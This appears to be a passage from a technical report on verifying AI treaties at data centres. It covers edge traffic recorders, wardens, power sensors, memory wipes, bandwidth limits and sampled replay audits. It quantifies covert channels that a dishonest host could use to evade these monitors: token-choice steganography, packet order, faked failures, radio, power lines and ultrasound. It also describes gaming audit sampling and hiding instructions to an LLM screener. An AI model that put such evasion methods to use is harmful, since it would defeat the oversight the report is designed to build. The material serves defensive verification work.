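| Choice of tokens in the model's answers | 200,000 GPUs at full capacity; 0.1 bits per token even though an auditor checks the answers | 40 megabits a second | 2.3 days |
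| Faked hardware failures | 96 failures a day; 13 bits each | About 1 kilobit a day | More than 17 million years |

A host can leak data through the number of packets it sends. A 100-gigabit link can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in each 10-millisecond window, so the host's choice of how many to send can encode about 19 bits (log₂ 625,000). At full capacity, the text from 200,000 GPUs would need about seven such links, which together could leak roughly 13 kilobits a second.

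The host could leak much more through the order of the packets. If 1,000 packets in a single window belong to 1,000 different connections, the host can encode about 8,500 bits in their order. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix how many packets each connection sends per window and let the warden decide the order of the connections. Quiet connections would presumably have to send filler. The host could then signal only by opening and closing connections, which should leak far less, although the paper gives no figure.

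**Model outputs.** A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. An auditor who knows the random number can repeat the calculation and should get the same token. But GPUs round their results slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. When two tokens are almost tied, an auditor who allows for rounding has to accept either, so the host can encode a message in these choices.

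Cankaya and colleagues take their figure from Rinberg and colleagues, who found that a host could use less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of 17 bits per token. That is just under 0.1 bits, so the total is

200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens a second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits a second.

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, which would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days, to send out. If nobody checked the answers, the same model could be sent out in about 20 minutes at the theoretical maximum rate.

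A leak of 40 megabits a second would largely defeat the recorder, because a host could train a model in secret and send it out of the building within three days. The same leak would let the host run a secret service for outside users. A hidden token takes 16 to 32 bits to send, so the host could hide one token in every 160 to 320 ordinary ones, equivalent to 0.3–0.6% of the site's output. Cankaya uses 0.1% as the benchmark for a worrying leak but admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

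The main countermeasure is to remove the auditor's need to allow for rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* shows that an auditor can reproduce outputs exactly, and can do so with software that imitates several kinds of NVIDIA GPU. The host has to record details such as which requests it processed together and which software versions it used. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also released software that gives repeatable results for a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed. If such methods cut the leak to 0.001 bits per token, leaking the terabyte would take about 230 days. That would be a big improvement, but a patient state might still consider the wait worthwhile.

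Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the warden pick the tokens. The AI server would send the warden about 50 likely candidates for each token. The warden would add just enough noise to their probabilities to hide the rounding differences, then send back the token it picks. This would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. The scheme is only an idea so far, and it would make every token depend on the warden.

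The host can send hidden data by cutting off an answer at a chosen point and blaming a broken machine. Meta's Llama 3 training run had about one unexpected interruption for every 50,000 hours of GPU time, which would mean 96 a day among 200,000 GPUs. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where it stops conveys about 13 bits, so 96 faked failures a day would convey about 1,250 bits, or roughly one long sentence.

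This estimate is too low, because it ignores software errors and the host's choice of which answer to cut off. If the site handles 20,000 requests a second, in line with Cankaya's assumptions, that choice adds about 25 bits per failure, but the total would still be under 4 kilobits a day. The verifier can check the recorded traffic for suspicious failure rates, and the warden could add random failures to obscure the host's signal.

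Even so, a 100-character result would fit into one day's faked failures, and the answer to a yes-or-no question needs only one bit. Catching a secret computation whose result is this short requires evidence of what the chips inside the data centre are doing.

Routine technical reports could also leak data. Suppose each of the 200,000 GPUs reports its temperature every second, and the host can falsify two bits of each reading without arousing suspicion. The host could then send 400 kilobits a second, far more than through the packet counts. The recorder fingerprints these reports like any other payload, so the parties have to limit them by agreement. Allowing only one averaged reading per GPU each hour would cut the leak to about 110 bits a second. Cankaya guesses that all the leaks from a site with 100,000 GPUs could be reduced to around 100 bits a second, but nobody has tested this against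 real traffic.

The estimates do not cover hidden messages going into the data centre. Customers' questions, pictures and files can contain almost anything, so the host could easily hide instructions in them. A warden could reword the questions, but that might make the answers worse. The estimates also assume that data can leave the building only through the recorded cables.

### What the recorder would cost

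Cankaya bases the cost estimate on a block of 256 GPUs that produces 385,000 tokens a second. Streaming services wrap each token in a standard message of about 250 bytes, so the block sends out about 0.77 gigabits a second. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such blocks and would send out roughly 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya had no data on the other traffic crossing a real site's boundary, so the estimate allows for 100 times as much, or 60 terabits a second.

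One FPGA can fingerprint 400 gigabits a second. It needs two transceivers, the parts that convert between light and electrical signals. The sum is therefore

150 FPGAs × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000.

This is about 0.009% of the cost of a $10 billion site. If the hundredfold allowance proved unnecessary, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough, and they would cost less than $12,000.

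The estimate covers only the cost of parts. It leaves out engineers' time and the physical security of the site, and it appears to leave out the extra processors that the two sides use to check each other. Even if the hardware cost ten times as much, it would be less than 0.1% of the site's price, and guarding the building will probably cost far more than recording its traffic.

Storage could also cost more than the recorder. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would produce up to 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year, which would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard disks. For 200,000 GPUs, the disks would cost about €45 million, roughly half a percent of the price of a $10 billion site. However, most of that traffic is the wrapping around each token, which is nearly the same every time. A host that stored only four bytes per token and rebuilt the wrapping when challenged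 could spend less than €1 million on disks.

A warden breakdown would also be expensive. All traffic has to pass through the warden, so if it fails, the machines behind it lose their connection. This protects the verifier's records but costs the host money. Cankaya estimates that one block of 256 GPUs could earn $100,000 a day, which would put the loss for a whole site of 200,000 GPUs at about $78 million a day. The host will reasonably insist on spare wardens, and the verifier will have to check those too.

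### Recorders at stock exchanges

Stock exchanges already record heavy traffic between parties with strong reasons to cheat. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, lets trading firms place their computers in its data centre so that their orders arrive sooner. According to the manufacturer, Arista, the exchange records these connections using 60 FPGA-based devices, each with a 32-gigabyte buffer to avoid losing data during bursts. Slides from Deutsche Börse (2018) show passive taps on more than 260 order lines, each recorded separately. The exchange gives firms its timestamps so they can check when their orders arrived.

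The order of arrival can decide who gets a trade, so the exchange needs extremely accurate clocks. Lohr and Neusüß explained in *Understanding an ultra-fast market through ultra-accurate time synchronization* (2019) that an order takes only 120 nanoseconds to transmit, while the exchange's clock signals could vary by 60 nanoseconds in either direction. They wanted to reduce the error to less than 10 nanoseconds.

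Deutsche Börse's use of FPGA recorders shows that they can handle fast networks reliably and that the firms whose traffic passes through them will accept them. But the exchange controls the building, the network and the recorders, and the firms it monitors are its tenants. An AI host would be monitored by somebody else's recorder inside a building that the host controls. Deutsche Börse can also read the orders, so it does not need to work from fingerprints.

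A cheating AI host would also behave differently from a cheating trader. A trader who wants to mislead the market has to send orders that other traders can react to, so the evidence is in the messages themselves. The host would try to make its messages look ordinary. The exchange therefore doesn't need a warden, and its experience provides little evidence about whether one would work. Its precise timestamps would even be a drawback in an AI recorder that sent them to the verifier, because the host could hide information in them.

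Military networks offer some evidence that a state can trust an FPGA in a sensitive place. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA network card approved for German, EU and NATO information up to SECRET. Infodas configures the chip in a secure facility after manufacture. But the card's users are allies, and a rival state would have little reason to trust it.

### What engineers have built

No complete Secure Gateway Device appears to exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A single 100-gigabit link is more than 2,500 times faster. Python is slow, so the simulation is a poor guide to the speed of real hardware. The researchers say the design still needs testing in practice.

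The separate parts are further along. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden called NetWarden by reprogramming a commercial network switch. It cleaned traffic at 100 gigabits a second and could track 200,000 connections at once. However, its users have to trust the switch, and rival states would not. According to the system overview, nobody has yet built a warden directly into the circuits of an FPGA, which a treaty would probably require. Fingerprinting is easier, since about 13% of a mid-range FPGA should be enough to fingerprint 400 gigabits a second.

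Since the paper appeared, at least two groups have begun working with real AI servers. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after an appeal by AI developers' staff in July 2026. The pilot combines network taps with a method for recomputing the model's outputs. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes, so its results should be more convincing than a developer's own demonstration. Amodo does not mention a warden or a coin-flip protocol in either project.

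Amodo has also built a prototype that limits how much data can enter and leave a tray of AI chips, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Such a limit could slow smuggling, but it does not record what passes through.

*Fides*, an open-source software project, fingerprints simulated records of GPU activity and lets a verifier check samples of them. It is not connected to real GPU traffic. Its documentation also reports Amodo's own assessment of 17 areas of engineering work needed for this kind of verification. Amodo rated only four as active, and rated the work on wardens against side channels as not on track.

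The next test could use one AI server, one gateway device and one server for checking the records, which Cankaya and colleagues think would represent a full site fairly well. They expect a small team of engineers to take a few months to build the device. The team should then pay people to try to smuggle data past it, preferably through the model's answers, where the estimated leak is largest.

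## Detecting computation and communication that the edge recorder misses

The Secure Gateway Device that Cankaya and colleagues propose covers only the cables that leave a data centre. A host could train a forbidden model for three months without sending anything out, or run a secret simulation of a weapon design whose yes-or-no result would pass the recorder undetected. The verifier needs evidence from inside the building to detect such work. It must also close routes that have no recorder, such as radio and power lines.

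### Taps on storage and accelerator links

Traffic on the storage links between AI chips and disks shows which model the host loaded, which data it used for training and when it saved a copy of a partly trained model. Accelerator links connect AI chips to one another. Chips that train a model together use these links to exchange *gradients*, the weight adjustments that each chip computes from its share of the data. Cankaya notes that such data are detailed enough to identify a particular computation. An auditor can therefore rerun part of a declared job and check whether a captured fragment belongs to it.

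A tap misses any traffic that stays below its level of the network. If the taps are between racks, chips in the same rack can exchange data without being recorded. Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips into a single group, and Cankaya warns that a whole frontier training run could finish inside one such group, where taps between groups would miss its traffic.

Fibre is fairly easy to tap with a passive splitter, but splitters do not work on the copper cables that connect chips over distances of up to about five metres. At current speeds the signal arrives so distorted that a receiver has to process it heavily to recover the data. Only the maker of a network switch could add a circuit that copies traffic inside the switch, where it is already in digital form, but this would add no delay. Engineers could also tap a *retimer*, a chip that cleans up the signal partway along a cable, but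 current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each and have no output for a copy. Cankaya expects either approach to need at least a year before manufacturing can start.

More of the traffic is moving to copper. NVIDIA already sells racks that connect 72 GPUs with copper, and Cankaya thinks NVIDIA's planned NVL576 could train one of today's frontier models in a single rack.

Even on fibre, there is too much traffic to record in full. The links from one block of 256 NVIDIA GPUs to other blocks can carry about 205 terabits a second, whereas the block's answers to customers need less than one gigabit a second. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fibre and using an optical switch to connect one fibre at a time, chosen at random, to a recorder. The recorder would process about 0.01% of the traffic. The host cannot predict which link will be recorded next, so it cannot reserve an unmonitored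 link for hidden work. If secret training makes up 1% of the transfers, 500 random samples have a 99% chance of including at least one training transfer (1 − 0.99^500).

To match a sample to a declared job, the auditor needs to know where the sample came from. Cankaya suggests that the host label each transfer with the job, model layer and training step. The host can't store all its internal traffic for later checks, so the recorder may have to keep samples rather than fingerprints. The recorder would then contain pieces of the host's model, which would make it a more attractive target than the edge recorder.

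Storage traffic is lighter and comes in bursts. In a system that DeepSeek documented, it averaged about 3 gigabytes a second with peaks of 40. Several blocks could share the same processors, which makes it feasible to fingerprint everything.

| Links tapped in a block of 256 GPUs | Method | Estimated cost | Share of the block's $12 million price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, on suitable fibre | Fingerprint everything | $35,000–60,000 | 0.3–0.5% |
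| Storage, after replacing transceivers | Fingerprint everything | $75,000–100,000 | 0.6–0.8% |
| Between blocks | Random samples | $25,000 | 0.2% |
| Optical links inside the block | Random samples | Up to $180,000 | Up to 1.5% |

At a $10 billion site, taps on the accelerator links would cost between $20 million and $150 million, compared with less than $1 million in parts for the edge recorder. The higher figure mostly reflects the cost of replacing transceivers that don't work with splitters. Cankaya estimates that replacing them in installed hardware would cost about 1% of the data centre's total, but that the figure falls to 0.1% if the host specifies compatible transceivers when it buys the machines. A government that expects to sign an agreement in a few years could save a lot of money by asking for compatible transceivers now.

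Taps also take light from the working link. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light causes a loss of −10 log₁₀(0.9), or 0.46 decibels (dB), plus up to 0.3 dB at the joins. Links between blocks can usually tolerate this loss. The cheaper fibre that many hosts use inside a block can tolerate only a 5% splitter, and only if the cables don't pass through patch panels. Even then, some links will have less light than they were designed for. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres to argue that a loss of 0.5 dB would noticeably increase failures across a large site. One brief dropout can interrupt a training job that uses thousands of chips.

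The recorder receives very little light. With a 10% splitter on a current 400-gigabit link, its signal is between 0.3 dB weaker and 2.7 dB stronger than a good receiver needs. On the next generation of links, the recorder will need an amplifier or a more sensitive detector.

Delay matters more here than at the edge, because chips training together repeatedly wait for one another. A splitter adds almost no delay, which is a strong reason to prefer it to any device that receives and retransmits the signal.

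Supply could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Covering the 100 million H100-equivalents that Cankaya expects worldwide by 2027 would take about 390,000 optical switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast put annual production in 2029 at just over 50,000.

### Measuring the current that a chip draws

A power sensor can monitor chips in copper-connected racks that a tap cannot reach. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one by placing a coil around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 and recording 23.4 hours of its current. The detection software learned only the current patterns of the declared activities, answering questions and sitting idle. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the GPU alternated between training and answering questions,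 the software detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds.

Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of AI training, and Kimpson reports that one of them caught only 43% of cases that used a disguise it had not seen before. A detector that learns what permitted work looks like seems better, because the verifier doesn't have to anticipate every disguise.

But the host can spoil the recording the software learns from. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second periods of declared work. Adding 18 periods of training, or 90 seconds, reduced detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor still recognised ordinary training and raised no alarm on the declared work, so it would have passed a simple check. The verifier therefore has to supervise the original recording and later test the monitor with disguised training as well as ordinary training.

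The test used one GPU and a small model, and nobody tried to adapt a disguise to the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would produce almost 23,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need a much stricter alarm rule. A power sensor would probably miss forbidden questions asked of an approved model, because answering them draws about the same current as answering permitted ones.

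### Timed questions about a machine's memory

A *memory challenge* tests what a machine stores. Suppose the host declares that a server holds a particular model. The verifier asks for the data at a random position and times the answer. Reading the server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds longer. A correct, fast answer therefore suggests that the data are on that server.

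*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* estimates that the difference is about ten times the timing noise on a well-tuned connection, but its author knows of no demonstration that tells one server's memory from another's this way. The host could also copy the model onto the server shortly before the question arrives, and the model's presence would not show what the host uses it for.

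The same technique can show that a machine has no spare memory for anything undeclared. The verifier has the host fill all the memory with incompressible data, then requests random parts of it. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), Perito and Tsudik introduced the first such software method in 2010, and every version until 2019 assumed that the machine had no outside help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) replaces that assumption with a time limit too short for the machine to relay the request to a distant helper.

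Engineers at Amodo adapted this method for AI servers, as they explain in Amodo's *Memory Wipes*:

1. The verifier sends the machine a random starting number.
2. The machine calculates a long series of values, each of which depends on earlier ones, and writes them over its memory.
3. The verifier, which has calculated some of the values itself, asks for them in an unpredictable order.
4. The machine has to return each value within a time limit, which Amodo set at one millisecond.

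A cheating host might keep a secret model in part of the memory and recalculate the values that should be there when the verifier asks for them. Amodo's main processor could calculate 40,900 values in a millisecond. The engineers therefore linked the values so that recalculating a missing one takes at least 65,536 calculations, or about 1.6 milliseconds. A host with a faster processor than the verifier knows about could still cheat.

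The calculation would take 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 billion bytes) if the machine treated its memory as a single unit. Splitting the memory into sections brings the estimate for one server of NVIDIA's GB200 system down to 43 minutes. Servers can do this in parallel, so *A system overview* puts the time for a whole pod, a unit of several racks, at tens of minutes.

Disks take much longer to wipe than memory. Amodo's test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, so wiping the 15 terabytes in a GB200 server could take more than 24 hours. Wiping memory every day would take up about 3% of the host's computing time, while wiping the disks just once a week would take up about 14%. The parties would do better to move the disks out of the servers and tap the storage links.

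The test can mislead in several ways:

- The host may have hidden a disk that the verifier does not know about.
- If the verifier tests machines one after another, the host can move its secret data to a machine that has already passed.
- Part of the memory has to hold the operating system. Amodo expects this part to be less than one gibibyte, but that is enough for a model with a billion parameters at one byte each.
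- Network switches have memory too, and nobody has worked out how to wipe it.

So far, Amodo has demonstrated the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, where it erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. The GB200 figures are extrapolations from tests on an H200 server. Amodo also had to correct its first published times because they left out part of the security requirement. Even if the method works at full scale, it only shows what is in memory at the time of the test, so it would miss a secret job that starts after one wipe and finishes before the next.

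### Limits on bandwidth between groups of machines

Another option is to restrict how much data each group of chips can exchange with the rest of the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to anything else. The slow link would carry text for customers but not the gradients of a large training run.

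Suppose the outside link carries one gigabit a second. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes 250 bytes including overhead, the group sends out about half a gigabit a second and can answer questions normally. But ordinary training exchanges a full set of gradients at every step, and one set for a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per gradient, would take almost four and a half hours to cross the link. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips, and the results support this separation between training and answering questions.

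A limit is simpler to operate than a tap because nobody has to analyse the traffic or store samples of it. It can rule out ordinary large-scale training across many groups, but not training inside one group, which becomes a bigger problem as racks become more powerful. It also doesn't prevent forbidden uses of an approved model or training methods that exchange updates rarely. For example, a host that needed to combine its groups' work only once a day could wait four and a half hours for the transfer.

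The limit would also constrain legitimate work. Many operators use one set of machines to read customers' questions and another to write the answers, with a fast link between them. Each group would have to contain both kinds of machine, and the host might have to rearrange its network.

### Closing the routes around the cables

All these measures assume that data can't bypass the monitored links. In April 2026, Cankaya wrote that the fastest known radio leak from a computer's memory carried about 1,000 bits a second, and considered the risk negligible with some basic defences. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, published *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. The paper cited a measured rate 300 times higher, and much faster routes for a host that hides special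 equipment in its servers.

| Route | Rates in the survey | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radio signals from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits a second at very close range; 100 through 15 centimetres of concrete | Metal enclosure and jamming |
| Power cables | 1 kilobit a second with software alone; several megabits with a hidden modem | Filters and added noise |
| Ultrasound through air | 800 kilobits a second at 0.7 metres; 180 at 6 metres | Metal sheets between racks; bends in the air ducts |
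| Ultrasound through metal | 17 megabits a second through 6 centimetres of steel | Air gaps and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits a second (estimate) | A grounded tank in which the water falls through air |

MIRI aims to hold the total leak to a few kilobits a second, using a formula for the most information a noisy channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N),

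where C is the rate in bits per second, B the range of frequencies available, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. The verifier can weaken the signal with shielding and strengthen the noise with a jammer. To limit a one-gigahertz radio band to one kilobit a second, it has to make the noise about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal, a difference of 62 dB. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 dB, but they don't have to admit the air, water, power and fibre that AI racks need.

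In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds eight racks. Cables and air enter through passages with at least two right-angle bends. A jammer inside produces random noise, and a sensor supplied with the noise pattern subtracts it to detect unauthorized signals. Engineers have demonstrated such subtraction with ordinary radio equipment, reducing the noise by 39 dB. To avoid detection, the host would have to keep its signal weak, which would make the signal easier to jam.

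Power cables are harder to protect because they have to let electricity through. Filters block high frequencies, but commercial ones typically leave a range of several kilohertz open. With a range of 10 kilohertz and a signal as strong as the noise, each cable could carry 10 kilobits a second, so the 64 cables serving the eight racks could carry 640 kilobits a second. MIRI would add noise to reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits a second, bringing the total to around the target.

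MIRI estimates that the parts for eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1–0.5% of the racks' price, and expects power filters to account for much of that cost. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Taking ten racks apart to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time. The design came out of three weeks of research, and MIRI recommends that states build a prototype and try to defeat it before relying on the design.

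A leak of 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years to carry a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. Keeping leaks to that rate therefore protects well against theft of a large model and against training across buildings. It does much less to stop short results from getting out, because the same leak could carry about 300 tokens a second at 16 bits each, or 27 million a day, which is enough for a secret research project to send out all its reports.

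### Combining the layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible sources of evidence into six layers: security features inside AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement by itself. None of the three technical layers is close to that yet, so the verifier has to use each one to cover gaps in the others.

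| Possible violation | Evidence that could reveal it | What the verifier loses if one source fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secret training across many racks | Taps between racks; power sensors | Without taps, it may detect training but not identify the model |
| Secret training inside one copper-connected rack | Power sensors; memory wipes; records from the chips | Without sensors, it may have no external evidence between wipes |
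| Forbidden use of an approved model | Edge recorder with recomputation; records from the chips; staff | Without the edge recorder, power readings would look normal |
| Results sent by radio or power line | Sensors in the enclosure; inspections | If these fail unnoticed, the edge recorder's records seem complete when they are not |
| A second, undeclared data centre | Tracking of AI chips; staff; intelligence | Equipment in the declared building cannot replace any of these |

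Sensors also have to be paired with recomputation. A power meter can show that a chip was busy, but an auditor has to rerun samples of the declared work to find out how much power it should have used. The host could run undeclared work within any error in that estimate. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, a 1% error could hide the work of 2,000.

The layers that depend on people need no new hardware and could start first. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations, giving them regular private contact with the verifier and paying them for reports of violations. The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. If each of 20 people has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With five people, it falls to 23%. A hidden job on machines that are already running may need only a handful of engineers,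 and a state can threaten all of them at once.

Losing one detection layer can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose three independent layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a violation, and the penalty for getting caught is 1.2 times what the host hopes to gain. Together, the layers have an 87.5% chance of detection, so the expected penalty is 1.05 times the gain and cheating is not worthwhile. If one layer fails, the chance drops to 75% and the expected penalty to 0.9 times the gain.

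In practice, the layers are not fully independent, because taps, power sensors and shielding all rely on the same guards, cameras and inspectors. A host that corrupts the inspection team could defeat all three, which in the example would leave no protection. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies do not depend on that team, so a verifier that already has taps would probably gain more from a good whistleblower programme than from another device in the same room.

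## Auditing the records without exposing the host's secrets

The verifier learns little from the fingerprints made by the recorder that Cankaya and colleagues propose until someone compares them with the original data. Those data include customers' questions and perhaps pieces of the host's software, so the host won't hand them over. The proposed solution is an *auditing environment*, an isolated set of computers that examines the data and releases only an agreed result. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes putting at least three small clusters of computers inside the host's building, which might take up only three racks in all. The host trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each has its own hardware, software and supply chain, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect all three.

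### One audit from start to finish

Suppose the host answered 17 billion requests yesterday. The verifier holds the fingerprints, and the host has kept the traffic along with a *manifest*, a list of which fingerprints belong to which request, file or other object. The audit has six steps:

1. The verifier picks fingerprints at random and sends its choice into the auditing environment over a one-way link.
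2. The host supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical details that a replay requires.
3. Each cluster checks the traffic against the fingerprints and reassembles the question and answer from the packets.
4. Each cluster runs the declared model again and checks that it produces the recorded answer.
5. Screening software looks for violations, such as an unapproved model or a forbidden use.
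6. The clusters compare their results. If they agree, the result leaves through splitters and a relay like those on the recorder, so both sides see exactly what goes out.

A host that can't produce the data, or produces data with the wrong fingerprint, fails the audit outright. A replay that gives a different answer is harder to interpret because a fault could have caused it, so the parties need an agreed procedure for investigating it.

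The clusters release nothing until they agree, so the host could block a damaging result by making its own cluster disagree. This would gain the host little, because a disagreement also triggers an investigation.

The screening result has to be very short, because a rigged screening program could use it to leak the host's encryption keys. The system overview describes a protocol in which a language model reads private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply can carry two bits, so 3,000 replies a day could carry 6,000 bits, enough for more than 20 keys. The parties should prefer a single pass or fail for the whole day's sample, which carries only one bit, and release more detail only after a failure.

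Screening is probably the least reliable step. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is easy, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone build a weapon takes judgement. If a language model does the screening, the host can also hide instructions to the model in the traffic. But the fingerprints would reveal any change to the old records, so the verifier can screen them again years later with better software, provided the host still has to keep the data.

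### Using a fast machine that nobody trusts

Replaying a large model requires AI accelerators, which are too complex for either side to check for backdoors. In the system overview, each party therefore pairs a small trusted computer with a fast untrusted accelerator. The small computer only has to handle files and compare numbers, so its owner can examine it thoroughly.

Suppose the host's record includes a list of numbers that the model's last layer produced while the model was answering a question. The trusted computer gives the accelerator the model and the text, but not the list. The accelerator does the calculation and returns its own list, which the trusted computer compares with the host's. Withholding the host's list prevents a rigged accelerator from copying it, so the practical way to produce a match is to do the calculation.

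A rigged accelerator can still return wrong numbers for an honest record, which would look like a fault. The host could also exploit the rigging, because it supplies the text and could hide the expected numbers in it. A Chinese verifier using NVIDIA chips to check an American data centre would have reason to worry about this. The verifier could repeat some of the replays on another manufacturer's chips or on ordinary processors.

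### How many records to check

The verifier can afford to replay only a tiny share of the records. If a fraction p of them is false, one random check misses the cheating with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

With 3,000 checks and a false rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding no false records is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the verifier has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The formula does not depend on the size of the site, so a site with 200,000 GPUs needs no more checks than one with 2,000, as long as there are far more records than checks. Setting the formula equal to 5% shows that if n checks find no false records, the verifier can be 95% confident that the false rate is no higher than roughly 3/n.

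| Clean checks | False rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Chance of detecting a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 99.995% |

At 17 billion requests a day, cheating on just 0.1% of them means 17 million forbidden requests. A host that hid only 100,000 forbidden requests among those 17 billion would have a 98% chance of passing 3,000 random checks. Sampling therefore works well for rules that a host has to break on a large scale, but it is poor at catching a short secret project.

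The formula also assumes that the host cannot influence which records are chosen. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) tested a design in which software derives the choice from the host's own fingerprints. The host can change a false record slightly, see which records the new fingerprints select, and try again until the selection misses the false ones. One attempt took 12.5 milliseconds with GPT-2, an early language model. Even if an honest selection would catch the host 95% of the time, the host would need only about 20 attempts, or a quarter of a second. The verifier must therefore supply the random choice after it has received the fingerprints. A recorder on the cable helps because it sends each fingerprint as the traffic passes, so the host gets no second attempt.

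Checks can also lose their independence when they come from the same batch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* gets its 3,200 checks by replaying 50 batches of 64 requests each. These checks have a 96% chance of detecting false records that make up 0.1% of the total, if those records are scattered across batches. If the host put them all into a few batches, the verifier would have made only 50 independent choices, and its chance of detection would drop to about 5%. The verifier should therefore draw its requests from different batches.

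Finally, the figure of 3,000 checks assumes that checking a false record always reveals that it is false. If it does so only half the time, the verifier needs about 6,000.

### Why honest replays can differ

AI chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A chip that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. GPU software often chooses the order based on how many requests it is processing together, which depends on how busy the service is.

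When rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens a model picks, the model generates the rest of the answer from different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model was asked the same question 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and gave 80 different answers.

An auditor can stop the differences from accumulating by feeding the recorded answer back into the model. The model predicts each token from the recorded text before it, and the auditor checks only whether the model would have picked the token that was recorded. The auditor also needs the *seed*, the number from which the host's software generated its random choices. This method is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the positions at once.

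Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that more than 98% of tokens matched with a shared seed. They could tell almost perfectly from 300 tokens whether a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method did worse when the honest baseline mixed different types of GPU, and for one model the auditor could no longer reliably distinguish a slight increase in randomness from ordinary rounding.

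*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to theft. An isolated server replays randomly chosen answers and looks for tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens were open to doubt. In one example, a thief who could have sent out a one-terabyte model in a day would need more than 200 days to do it undetected. The method assumes a trustworthy log of all traffic, a secret selection of answers and no side channels. A company checking its own servers might meet these conditions, but a treaty verifier would need the recorder, the random challenge and the shielded building to provide them.

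Even a low mismatch rate per token adds up over a whole answer. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41–87% of honest answers, depending on the model. A check that required exact matches would therefore fail an honest host on those answers. Their test instead combines weak evidence from many answers and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. When the attacker did not know the seed, the test caught the leak every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

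But a dishonest host would know the seed and could confine its hidden message to near-ties. On one model, an attacker who did this leaked 0.03 bits per token without being detected in 250 answers. At that rate, the 200,000-GPU site from the earlier estimates would leak a one-terabyte model in just over a week. A longer test might detect the leak, but nobody should rely on statistics alone at that scale.

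**Exact replay.** The host can't blame mismatches on rounding if the auditor reproduces the rounding exactly, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* proposes. This requires the host to record the software versions, the type of GPU, the exact weights, how it divided the model among GPUs, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The paper's emulator, which runs on ordinary processors, matched all 71 million intermediate numbers in one test on part of a small Qwen model. If emulation makes the work ten times slower, replaying 3,200 requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token might take about 30 server processors.

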